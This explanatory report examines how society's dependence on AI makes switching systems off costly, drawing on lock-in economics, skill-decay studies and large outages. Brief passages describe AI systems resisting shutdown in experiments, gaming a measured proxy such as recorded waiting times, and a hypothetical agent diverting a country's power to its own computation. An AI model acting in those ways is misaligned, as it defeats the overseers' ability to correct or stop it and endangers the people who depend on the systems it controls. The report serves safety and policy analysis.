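# Societal dependence on AI systems and the rising cost of switching them off

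## What does it mean that an AI can be switched off in principle but not in practice?

Society depends on an artificial intelligence (AI) system when companies, public services or infrastructure would suffer serious loss if the system stopped, because no adequate substitute is ready. The people in charge may have both the legal right and the technical means to switch it off, but the shutdown cost deters them. This cost is everything lost because the system is off, including harm to people, until a substitute works. Some researchers who study the dangers of AI worry that this cost could keep a system running long after people have good reason to distrust it.

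Suppose a hospital group has used one AI system for three years to read scans, rank the patients in its emergency departments, check prescriptions and draw up staff rotas. One morning the company that supplies the underlying AI reports signs that the AI is pursuing a goal nobody gave it, and says it can no longer vouch for the AI's output. The hospital's IT manager can cut the connection in a minute. But the group has let most of its night-shift radiologists go, its paper forms are out of date, and its younger doctors have never ranked a full waiting room unaided. Switching the system off today will harm patients, and leaving it on may also harm patients, though nobody can say how many or when. The directors leave it on and ask for a further report.

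There is some evidence that skills fade in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI, cites a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. This is only one study of one task, though. A loss of that size would not by itself keep a hospital from going back to manual reading, and the missing radiologists would be a much bigger obstacle.

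### Models, providers, agents and misalignment

The hospital bought an AI system, but the fault is in an AI model within it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes models as the engine of AI systems, the part that performs prediction, classification, decision-making or generation. A system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, to make a usable application. The provider is the company that supplies the model, usually by running it on its own computers and selling access. Many otherwise unrelated systems may use the same model. Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download.

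An AI agent is an AI that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. It may create files, take actions on the web or delegate work to other agents, but the model can act only through other software. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, points out that a model asked to send an email only outputs a request, and the program holding the email account sends the message. Such programs are conventional software, and their operators can stop them by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model outputs. This is the sense in which AI ordinarily has an off switch.

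A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, and it can do so without malice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Misalignment can also arise when developers reward an imperfect measure of what they want. For example, a hospital system rewarded for short recorded waiting times might learn to record shorter times without reducing the actual waits.

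### Why an off switch may fail

Switching off an AI may fail because nobody can find or stop all the copies. Once other people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot recall it. Even a model that stays with its provider may run as many instances in several data centres and countries, each feeding its output to other software. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that stopping one instance ends the wider activity only if the remaining parts depend on it or someone can interrupt them too.

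An attempt to switch off an AI may also fail because the system acts to prevent it, a behaviour that experimenters have produced in tests. People disagree about how worrying this is. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the existing arguments need substantial further assumptions and evidence to support fears of an existential catastrophe.

Switching off may also fail because people will not accept the consequences. This third obstacle, the subject of this report, would remain even if Thorstad is right about resistance and engineers could track every copy of every model. The hospital's model runs in one known place, on the provider's computers, and does not resist being switched off. The IT manager has the password and the directors have undoubted authority to use it, yet the system stays on. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation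 that keeps legal authority and physical access but finds intervention ever harder because it has no workable alternative. They do not regard this as inevitable. They write that switching a model off is a practical and effective safeguard in many settings, and that independent fallbacks, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions make it easier.

Leaving the system on is not always a mistake. If a shutdown would certainly kill several patients and the provider's warning rests on one ambiguous test, the directors may be choosing well. Shutting down becomes the better choice once the probability of serious harm passes some level, the shutdown threshold. "Not in practice" therefore has a fairly definite meaning: the losses from a shutdown exceed what the people who must bear them will accept, given what they know of the danger. Those losses can grow with every year of reliance, even if people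 learn nothing more about the danger.

The usual definition of losing control of AI groups these obstacles together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts control as lost when regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The untraceable copy and the system that defeats its operators fit "impossible", while the hospital can fit "extremely costly". The report does distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely too heavily on AI for decisions or other important functions. The report and most of the experiments concentrate on the active kind, so the passive kind has had less direct study than its plausibility seems to warrant.

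Halting an AI system also does not restore whatever depended on it. Perez imagines a misaligned agent that controls a country's energy allocation and diverts power to its own computation. This shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of the country's drinking water. The operators halt the agent, but the plants need days to recover, and the population has no other supply in the meantime. Dependence on desalination is a real vulnerability, even without AI. In early September 2026, a bloom of cyanobacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

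### How much goes off, and for how long

The consequences of switching AI off vary greatly with how much of it is switched off and for how long, but people who say that society could not do it rarely specify either.

Stopping a single model is the least disruptive option. Its provider can often replace it with an older or weaker one, and a hospital that uses it then loses some accuracy and spends some weeks checking that its software still works. Stopping a whole provider is harder, since every customer must move to a rival at once. Each pays a switching cost, the one-off expense of adapting to a different system, and the rivals may not have enough computers to serve them all. But stopping only one model may not be enough, because if the fault lies in how the provider trains its models, the replacement may share it.

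If all advanced AI is stopped, organisations cannot switch to a rival system and must fall back on older software and people. Each organisation's fallback also depends on other organisations that have just lost their own AI. A hospital, for example, can return to telephone calls and paper if the pharmacy, the ambulance service and the blood bank can answer. The total loss is therefore likely to be greater than the sum of what each organisation would lose if only its own AI were stopped.

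The effects of a shutdown also depend on how long it lasts. Most services can postpone work for a few hours, so the serious losses fall on those that cannot, such as emergency care. Over months the delays cause harm, but managers also have time to hire, retrain staff and buy something else. Even a permanent shutdown need not cause unlimited losses, because they continue only until a substitute works, and people have a strong reason to build one if they know the system is never coming back. They may still permanently lose whatever the AI did that no substitute can match. A shutdown of uncertain length can be worse in one respect than one of known length or a permanent one, because nobody knows whether to rebuild or wait.

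One model could almost certainly be switched off for an afternoon, but the claim that AI "cannot be switched off" is far more plausible when it refers to shutting down all advanced AI for a year.

### From Butler to gradual disempowerment

The worry is much older than computers. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the name Cellarius. Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life that people were breeding to succeed them, and proposed, with some irony, that people destroy every machine at once. Anyone who called this impossible, he wrote, would prove that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". For Butler, being unable to give up the machines already amounts to having lost control of them. This test is too severe, because people cannot give up farming either,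 and few would say that they are enslaved to their crops. But Butler saw that people would be the ones refusing to stop, since the machines in his letter still need humans to feed, repair and reproduce them.

The next version appears in *Why the future doesn't need us*, a Wired essay by Joy (2000), chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy quoted a long passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people and injured many others. Joy called those acts murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski starts from the assumption that machines come to do everything better than people. People then hand over one decision after another because the machines' decisions bring better results, until the decisions needed to keep society running are too complex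 for anyone to make unaided. By that stage, "turning them off would amount to suicide". Kaczynski expressly sets aside both a voluntary surrender of power and a seizure of it by the machines. He adds to Butler's version an account of how society could reach that point gradually, through choices that each look sensible. He offers no evidence that the process would go so far, and he does not discuss the long middle stretch in which a shutdown would be painful but survivable.

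Officials at the British foreign ministry later put the practical question to a visiting speaker: if AI gets too dangerous, can we just unplug it? The speaker's answer became the forum essay *Can't we just unplug it?*, which gives the name "un-unpluggability" to whatever makes a system hard to shut down and lists six sources of it:

- rapidity, when a system gains power faster than people can react;
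- imperceptibility, when people notice its power or its harmful ends too late;
- robustness, when spare parts and copies leave no single point at which to stop it;
- dependence, when removing it would damage other things of value;
- defence, which covers weapons and hacking but also propaganda and legal protection;
- expansionism, when it copies itself or grows.

Robustness and expansionism belong with the copies that nobody can stop, and defence belongs mostly with resistance. Rapidity and imperceptibility lead people to act too late, which can make any of the other difficulties worse. The essay also makes a point about dependence that Butler and Kaczynski missed. The things a shutdown would damage belong to people who then have a reason to fight it, so one must ask who the "we" is that intends to pull the plug. The essay predicts, without measurements to support it, that this kind of damage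 will be the most immediate obstacle with AI, and that emotional attachment to AI systems will produce perhaps as much resistance as economic need.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, fear that economies, cultures and states will cease to need people, whereas the earlier writers feared that people would come to need machines. They argue that these institutions serve human interests tolerably well largely because they cannot run without human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can strike, refuse orders or withhold support. States that rely on oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens. If AI takes over the work, people lose that leverage, and with it much of their power to insist on a change of course. Firms and individuals may also stop investing in a human skill because they expect AI to take it over, so that people lose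 the skill they would need as a fallback before the AI has arrived.

On this argument, people might notice the problem and still not stop it, because companies that profit from AI can use their growing wealth to sway the governments and public opinion that might restrain them. This could happen even if no AI system is misaligned and no shutdown order ever fails. The argument depends heavily on AI displacing people across nearly all kinds of work, and economists disagree about whether that will happen. If large areas of work remain that only people can do, people will keep much of their leverage.

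### Do people not stop dangerous things?

All four versions face the same objection, that people do stop valuable things when the danger is plain. For example, on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. As Perez recounts, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, then restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. Anthropic withdrew the models even though it disputed that the danger justified the order.

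The episode shows that a provider can and will withdraw a leading model from all its users. But it is a weak test of dependence, because Fable 5 had been publicly available for only three days. Hardly anyone could have dismissed staff or abandoned a manual procedure because of it.

Perez's wider evidence is mixed. He had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of harm from a public database, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, he found that legal authority or technical capacity was missing. He does not list cost among the missing elements, which supports the objector, but incidents such as deepfakes and biased risk scores are weak evidence about a system that a hospital cannot do without. He also cites aviation research that supports the other side. In an unstable approach, an aircraft nears the runway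 outside safe limits and the pilot is supposed to break off the landing and go around. Pilots do so in only about 3% of cases, even though the danger is known, the rules require it and the manoeuvre is available.

So people clearly do give up valuable things sometimes. The evidence from outages, bans and phase-outs has to show whether they still do so after years of relying on them, when no substitute is ready and the danger is disputed.

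## How does dependence on a technology build up and become hard to reverse?

A society can become dependent on a technology without anyone deciding that it should. Many people adopt the technology separately, each for good reasons, and each adoption can make the next one more attractive. Economists study such processes as path dependence, which means that an outcome depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions. One possible outcome is lock-in, where past choices make switching too costly even when a better option exists.

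### A model in which an early lead decides the outcome

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled two new technologies, A and B, competing for users. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order. Each takes whichever technology pays more at that moment and keeps it. Half of them (type R) naturally prefer A and half (type S) prefer B, but both technologies improve with use. The payoff from a technology is

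payoff = v + r × n

where v is its value to that adopter if nobody else uses it, n is the number of people who have already adopted it, and r is the gain from each of them. An adopter abandons a natural favourite once the rival's lead in users exceeds the difference in v divided by r.

Suppose each adopter values their favourite technology at 10 and the other at 8, and each existing user adds 1 to a technology's value (r = 1). Once either technology leads by three users, every new adopter will choose it, including those who favour the other.

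| Arrival | Type | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice | Users of A | Users of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 10 | 8 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | S | 9 | 10 | B | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | R | 11 | 9 | A | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | R | 12 | 9 | A | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | R | 13 | 9 | A | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | S | 12 | 11 | A | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | S | 13 | 11 | A | 6 | 1 |

The sixth adopter prefers B but takes A, and everyone who comes later will also take A, because its lead can now only grow. A is ahead only because of the order in which adopters arrived. If the three S types had come first, the fourth adopter would have got 10 from A or 11 from B, and all seven would have chosen B.

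*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix, explains that one technology's lead over the other moves up or down by one at random, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses, until one of them locks in. In this example, each technology starts with an even chance of winning. If adopters follow their natural taste when the payoffs tie, the first choice of A raises its chance to two in three.

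The worse technology can also win. In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Puffert reproduces a version in which the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from A or 4 from B, but A's payoff rises by 1 with every ten adoptions and B's by 3. Each newcomer chooses A because its payoff is higher at the time. After 90 adoptions, A's payoff is 19, while B's would have been 31 with the same number of adoptions.

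Small inducements cannot undo lock-in. An eighth adopter of type S would need a subsidy of more than 3 to choose B, and the required subsidy grows with every further user of A. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an early version of the work, draws the same conclusion about marginal taxes and subsidies. Adopters in this simplified model cannot wait and do not look ahead, and no company owns either technology or sets its price. AI companies own their systems and can cut prices to win users, so the model fits AI imperfectly.

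### Typewriters and coal wagons

Economists have argued about whether harmful lock-in is common outside such models, mainly using the typewriter as their example. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that the standard QWERTY keyboard won through an accident of timing. Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers adapted it to Remington's QWERTY machines. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the keyboard that offices had. By the 1890s makers could change a keyboard more cheaply than typists could retrain, so rival makers fitted QWERTY to their own machines. David believed that the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s was much better, and cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists to use it paid for itself within ten days.

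Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. *Typing Errors*, their 1996 article for general readers in Reason, criticizes the Navy study. In that study, 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak machines improved by 75%, while 18 who had further training on QWERTY improved by 28%. But the study calculated the Dvorak group's gain from first and last scores, and the QWERTY group's from averages of several early and late tests. Averaging the early tests alone cut QWERTY's measured gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the Dvorak keyboard, apparently ran the experiment.

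In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis accept that past choices constrain later ones, and that people sometimes regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew at the time. They doubt that people often stay with a worse technology when they know of a better one and switching would be worthwhile. They argue that anyone who owns the better product can profit by getting people to switch, for instance by selling it below cost until enough people use it.

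Much of Liebowitz and Margolis's criticism of the keyboard story holds up. Puffert accepts that retraining typists would not pay, and cites estimates of Dvorak's advantage from 2% to about 10%. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, go further and call QWERTY's inferiority a misconception. But Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's account of how typing lessons spread the keyboard. David's observation that the users became harder to change than the machines also still stands.

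British coal wagons are a better example of harmful lock-in. The historian Scott, cited by Puffert, estimated that replacing the small, antiquated wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. Yet they stayed in use until the state nationalised the railways and collieries after the Second World War. The better option was known, but no single party could profit by acting alone, because the collieries owned many of the wagons, regulation protected those owners, and the railways would have saved little until most of the wagons had gone.

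Whether adopting an AI system was a mistake hardly affects how hard it is to shut down. A hospital may pick the best AI on the market, using all the information available, and learn three years later that it is misaligned. Liebowitz and Margolis would correctly say that nobody chose inefficiently, but the hospital would find the AI just as hard to give up.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change has become slow and expensive. Arthur's model offers one explanation of why change becomes hard, since a handful of early adopters can determine which of two technologies prevails before anyone has learned much about either.

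The dilemma describes a tendency with exceptions. People foresee some harms early, and a change can become easier when a substitute appears, though carbon lock-in shows how long an energy system can persist even so. A misaligned AI model might behave well in ordinary use for years, so people could discover the problem very late. But developers now replace their models every few months, which gives customers repeated chances to drop a particular one. Over the years, it is mostly the organisation around the model that becomes harder to change.

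### Layers of dependence on AI

Dependence on AI builds up in layers, and a customer who leaves has to rebuild each one. Good measurements of how long this takes are lacking, so the times below are rough estimates based on comparable work. They assume that money is available.

The first layer is data and interfaces. The hospital's scans must reach the AI, and its findings must reach the doctors' screens. To replace the AI, IT staff must export and convert the records and connect another system, which may take days if the formats are standard and months if they are proprietary. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) cites research that identifies proprietary interfaces and poor portability as main causes of lock-in in cloud computing.

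Dependence next builds up in workflows and in prompts, the written instructions that staff give a model. Over time, staff learn how to phrase requests and which answers to double-check. Another model makes different mistakes, which the old checks may miss. Rewriting the prompts takes days, but retesting a clinical procedure takes weeks or months. The Pentagon faced this kind of work in 2026, when it had to replace Anthropic's Claude.

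Software written by AI keeps running when the AI is off, so people notice the loss only when they have to change the software. Schieferdecker uses the term "software production lock-in" for an organisation that has fitted its development knowledge, agent workflows and tests to one AI model or platform. Such an organisation depends on the supplier for its ability to make and repair software as well as for finished products. This dependence matters more for some teams than for others. In field experiments with 4,867 developers that Schieferdecker cites, an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26% on average. A team that lost such an assistant, and was otherwise unchanged, would finish about a fifth fewer tasks, which most organisations could bear. But a team that has never read its own code would first have to work out what the code does, then write the missing tests and documentation,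 which could take a year or more for a large system.

Staff cuts are slower to reverse. Rehiring takes months if the former employees are still available. Otherwise, replacements have to be trained, and a qualified doctor needs roughly five more years to become a radiologist. If all advanced AI were shut down, every hospital would also be recruiting from the same small pool of radiologists.

The people who stayed may have lost skills. A doctor who once read scans well can probably recover the skill with weeks or months of practice, but one who never learned needs the full training and someone able to teach it.

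The last layer is the other systems built on top of the hospital's AI. Perhaps the ambulance service sends patients wherever the AI predicts a free bed, and an insurer pays according to the AI's codes. Each organization would have its own data, software and staff to restore. As with the coal wagons, none of them gains much by changing until the others do, so restoring this layer could take years even if every repair is simple.

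An organisation can work on several layers at once, so the total time can be shorter than the sum of these times. Switching from one model to another mostly involves changing the data connections, the prompts and some of the code. Doing without AI also requires restoring the staff and their skills, which accounts for most of the years needed.

### How quickly skills fade

The best-known study of skill loss appeared in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had started using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and in 22.4% after. The rate fell by six percentage points, or about 21% of its original level,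 which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises as a fall of about 6%. The researchers did not assign doctors to AI at random, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients may explain part of the drop. The study also does not show whether the doctors would have recovered with practice.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) collects studies of how people perform after relying on AI or other automation. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), students who had unrestricted use of the AI model GPT-4 over four 90-minute sessions then scored 17% lower than a control group in an exam without it. The deficit disappeared when the AI gave hints instead of answers. These students were still learning the material, so the AI seems to have kept them from developing a skill rather than eroding one they already had. In another study, 38% of airline pilots failed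 basic tests of situational awareness in a simulator after years of flying with automation, although pilots' hand skills held up well. The 38% is a failure rate at one point in time, but Park and colleagues treat it as a 38% decline by assuming that nearly all the pilots would once have passed.

Based on these studies, some skill loss is likely, and it may occur within months. They provide very little evidence about what happens after ten years or how fast people relearn.

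### The enrichment paradox

Park and colleagues try to fill that gap with a model. In it H is human skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Skill changes over time according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term represents learning, which proceeds at rate α, only on the tasks people still do themselves, and faster when they already have some skill. The small number ε keeps learning possible when no skill remains. The second term represents forgetting, at rate β. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's ability exceeds their own and when others delegate. Lower skill therefore leads to more delegation, which lowers skill further.

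In the simulations, average skill stays above 0.80 while the AI's ability is below 0.80, on a scale where 1 matches an expert, but falls to 0.16 once the AI reaches 0.90. A better AI can therefore leave people unable to cope without it. The paper's most important prediction for a shutdown is that skill near zero recovers extremely slowly even if people stop using AI altogether, because learning at that level depends almost entirely on the parameter ε, which the paper sets at 0.01.

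The paper's figures for this recovery conflict. Its supplement gives about 2,000 time units for people starting from nothing to regain half of full skill, while the main text gives a recovery time of 77.8. Solving the equation with the paper's learning rate of 0.05 gives about 92. If people forget at the same rate, which is within the range the paper tests, a skill they delegate completely also takes about 92 units to fall to 1% of its starting level. In that case recovery is slow, but not orders of magnitude slower than the loss, which is what the paper claims.

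Park and colleagues also write that a society would need centuries to recover from a decade of delegation. If the rates they fit to international school test scores are yearly, recovery would take about 350 years, but ten years of complete delegation would erase only about 4% of the skill. A large loss within a decade, followed by centuries of recovery, would require both fast forgetting and very slow learning.

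Some of the assumptions are doubtful too. The equation treats a person who has lost a skill like one who never had it, although people usually relearn faster than they first learned. A higher ε partly allows for this, and raising it to 0.25 cuts the paper's recovery time from 77.8 units to 28. But ε also represents all education and training, and the equation keeps it fixed, whereas a society that wanted a skill back could spend more on teaching or bring in experts from abroad. The fit to school scores doesn't test the threshold either, because it uses internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and many other things changed in schools over those two decades. Park and colleagues say that the evidence supports their decay rates but that the threshold remains a hypothesis.

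If a hospital closes its training programme and the last people who could teach manual scan reading retire, relearning the skill will probably take far longer than it would have a few years earlier. Regular practice at reading scans without AI would delay the point when nobody is left to teach it.

### Why AI may be easier to replace than older software

Older business software locked customers in partly because users had to learn its menus and commands and programmers had to write code for its interfaces. AI models take instructions in ordinary language. A hospital's prompts are mostly plain English, which any capable rival model can follow, so its staff would have little to relearn if it switched. The rival model can also help with the move by converting records, rewriting connections and explaining undocumented code. Schieferdecker writes that standards for AI-based software development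 have not fully settled, which leaves room to insist on open ones. All this could make it much faster to move data, prompts and code to a new system.

AI help with switching systems does much less for staff and skills. Prompts that work well on one model may fail on another in ways that only testing reveals, and a hospital that suspects its model of misalignment would be unwise to let that model design its own replacement. A shutdown of all advanced AI would remove this help when everyone needed it. Easy switching may also deepen dependence on AI in general, because a hospital that can change suppliers within a month has less reason to keep its night-shift radiologists.

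## What do large outages show about dependence on automated systems?

An outage takes a system away without anyone's agreement. Outages can therefore show how suddenly losing a system affects the people who rely on it, but not whether they would have accepted that loss to avoid some danger. None of the outages below involved a misaligned AI, and the two largest affected security software and cloud computing.

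### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that organisations install on their computers to detect intruders. At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, the company sent Falcon a small file describing new attack techniques to look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the file contained bad data and that a bug in the company's checking software let it through. The file made Falcon read memory outside the proper range. Because Falcon runs deep inside Windows, this error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes.

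By then, about 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft. But Falcon's customers include many large organisations, so airlines, banks, hospitals and broadcasters lost systems on the same morning. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its loss at about $500 million. Parametrix, which insures against cloud failures, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue), excluding Microsoft. That estimate came from a model rather than the companies' accounts, and it omits smaller firms, most public bodies and everyone outside the United States.

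Withdrawing the file did little for computers that had already crashed, because most of them crashed again at every start, before they could download a correction. Technicians had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. Many organisations encrypt their disks, so their technicians also needed a recovery key for each machine, and some organisations had stored the keys on servers that had crashed too. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), it took until 29 July, ten days later, for the number of Windows computers connected to Falcon to return to about 99% of its earlier level.

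CrowdStrike let customers stay one or two versions behind the newest release of Falcon, so that others would encounter any faults first. Some customers did this, but the setting applied only to the program itself. The files describing attacks went to everyone at once, so these customers' computers could crash too.

Paper worked better as a fallback for family doctors in England. Many of them lost their appointment and records system that day and went back to paper notes and handwritten prescriptions. They saw patients more slowly, but they still knew how to do the work.

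### The AWS failure of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers, storage and software to other companies. Its failure on 20 October 2025 began in DynamoDB, a database service, at a group of data centres in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to two copies of a program that keeps DynamoDB's entry in the internet's address directory up to date. One copy was running unusually slowly and wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. The other copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the entry empty. Other programs could no longer find DynamoDB. The automation could not repair the empty entry, so engineers had to restore it themselves, which they did in a little over two and a half hours.

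The disruption continued for another twelve hours. The software that manages AWS's physical servers relies on DynamoDB to maintain its connections to them, and it had lost many of those connections. When DynamoDB returned, the software had so many connections to re-establish that the attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually cleared the queue by limiting new requests and restarting the management machines. New servers then came into use before their network connections were ready. Automatic health checks began to remove equipment from service, some of it healthy. Engineers stopped this by turning off automatic failover, which was meant to protect customers from faulty equipment.

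ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services affected. At companies that ran their call centres on AWS, callers heard busy tones or silence. CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, estimated insured losses at $38 million to $581 million. Total losses were probably larger than insured losses, because cyber insurance policies often pay only after a waiting period of eight hours or more.

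Some customers discovered that they depended on Virginia even though their data was elsewhere. For about an hour and a half, customers anywhere in the world could not use a common type of account to log in to Redshift, an AWS database for analysing data, because Redshift looked up those accounts in Virginia. AWS's support desk moved to another region as planned, but a faulty account-checking system then locked out legitimate customers. Akamai, which sells competing cloud services, points out that many customers' written instructions for switching to a backup by hand relied on AWS controls that were also down.

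Other preparations worked. Customers with live copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, and rented servers that were already running kept running. A backup was useful as long as neither it nor the means of turning it on relied on the part that had failed.

### AI services in 2026

AI services fail fairly often, but their longest well-documented outages of 2026 lasted hours rather than days. The chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek was down for 7 hours and 13 minutes on 30 March. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Outage Shakes AI Service Used by 355M Worldwide* puts its users at more than 355 million, and Reuters' *China's DeepSeek AI chatbot suffers longest outage since viral rise* (2026) reports that the company gave no reason for the outage.

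OpenAI published much more about its outage of 23 July, which disrupted ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the interface that other companies' software uses to reach its models. According to OpenAI, an infrastructure provider was doing routine network maintenance when its system extended the work to devices it was not meant to touch, cutting off traffic to and from one region. After the provider reversed the change, its automatic defences against malicious floods of traffic switched on and dropped traffic in further regions. Full recovery took 6 hours and 42 minutes. During the outage, btw.media reported that OpenAI had not named the provider. A hospital that buys AI from two companies as a precaution may therefore be unable to tell whether both rely on the same network.

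OpenAI had already run short of spare capacity on 19 July. According to ilert's *OpenAI*, one copy of a database that checks users' identities went offline for maintenance, and the remaining copies could not handle the load. The automatic failover moved too little traffic elsewhere, so engineers redirected traffic by hand and restored service within an hour.

The closest event so far to a general AI shutdown happened on 3 September 2026, when Claude, ChatGPT and Grok failed on the same day and some users also had trouble with Google's Gemini. The times in Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), a Slovenian magazine report, indicate that Claude was impaired for almost three hours, ChatGPT and Grok for about two hours each, and all three at once for roughly one hour. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the companies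 identified no common cause, so the overlap could have been a coincidence or the result of a hidden shared dependency. Users who had lost one service may also have overloaded the next, but this is a guess.

*Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT alone in the United States. Complaints show that people noticed the outages but do not measure what they lost, and reliable loss estimates for these AI outages are lacking. Monitor remarked that, surprisingly, the world did not stop. This is mildly reassuring about an interruption of an hour or two on a working day, but it is almost no evidence about the effects of a week-long outage.

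Serious disruptions to AI services are becoming more common by one measure. The research firm Ookla counted the days on which complaints about a service exceeded ten times that service's median. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports 6 such days across four services in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Part of the increase may reflect growth in use, because Ookla calculated one median for the whole period. A service that gained many users would pass the threshold more easily towards the end, even if it failed no more often.

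### Why recovery takes longer than the repair

In each of the larger cases, people fixed the original fault well before users had their service back.

| Outage | Original fault corrected after | Service largely restored after |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | about 10 days |
| AWS, October 2025 | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes |
| OpenAI, 23 July 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | 6 hours 42 minutes |

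The recoveries were slow for different reasons. CrowdStrike's customers had millions of separate machines to repair, and AWS had a backlog that grew faster than its systems could clear it. OpenAI's delay came from a safeguard that reacted badly to the recovery.

On 13 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours after a network failure during work on old equipment. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights between that Friday and Sunday, according to The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026). Such a stop leaves aircraft and crews in the wrong places, so disruption continues after the network is restored.

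The FAA, Microsoft's email, Chase bank and Apple all had outages within six days, which led some politicians and commentators to suspect a common cause. In *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, Gioino (2026) reports that the research director at Ookla, which owns the outage tracker Downdetector, sees no link between them. His data show that large outages have become rarer since about 2022, excluding the pandemic years. The cluster is therefore poor evidence that society is becoming more fragile. Rarer failures could deepen dependence, because people get less practice at managing without the system.

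### How an outage differs from a shutdown

Multiplying the loss from a one-day outage by the number of days in a planned shutdown could greatly overestimate or underestimate the loss from the shutdown.

Suppose the hospital group reads 200 scans a day with AI, and its remaining radiologists can read 120 unaided. A one-day outage leaves 80 scans unread. Staff expect the AI back in the morning, so they postpone the least urgent scans and clear them with a few evenings of overtime. After 30 days without AI, the backlog is 2,400 scans, and some of them show tumours that have been growing in the meantime. The harm is far more than thirty times that of a one-day outage, so extrapolating from short outages understates the harm of a shutdown that lasts for weeks.

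Adaptation, however, reduces the losses from a long outage. If after two months the hospital hires enough agency radiologists to read 200 scans a day, the backlog stops growing and the continuing loss is mostly their pay. Projecting losses from the worst weeks over several years would therefore overstate the total, provided there are radiologists to hire.

Advance notice also makes a planned shutdown less disruptive than an outage. With a month's warning, the hospital could book those radiologists, print current patient lists and postpone routine operations. Most of this advantage would disappear if the hospital had only an hour's warning, as might happen if the provider found that its model was doing something dangerous. Outages can also involve damage that an orderly shutdown would avoid, such as the crash of 8.5 million computers.

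Outages understate the harm of switching off advanced AI for two other reasons. Most outages stop one company's service while its rivals keep working, whereas a wider shutdown could stop all advanced AI. People also still trust the work a system did before an outage. If a provider shuts down a model because it is misaligned, a hospital that used it to read scans may have to recheck months of past scans while it is short of people to read new ones.

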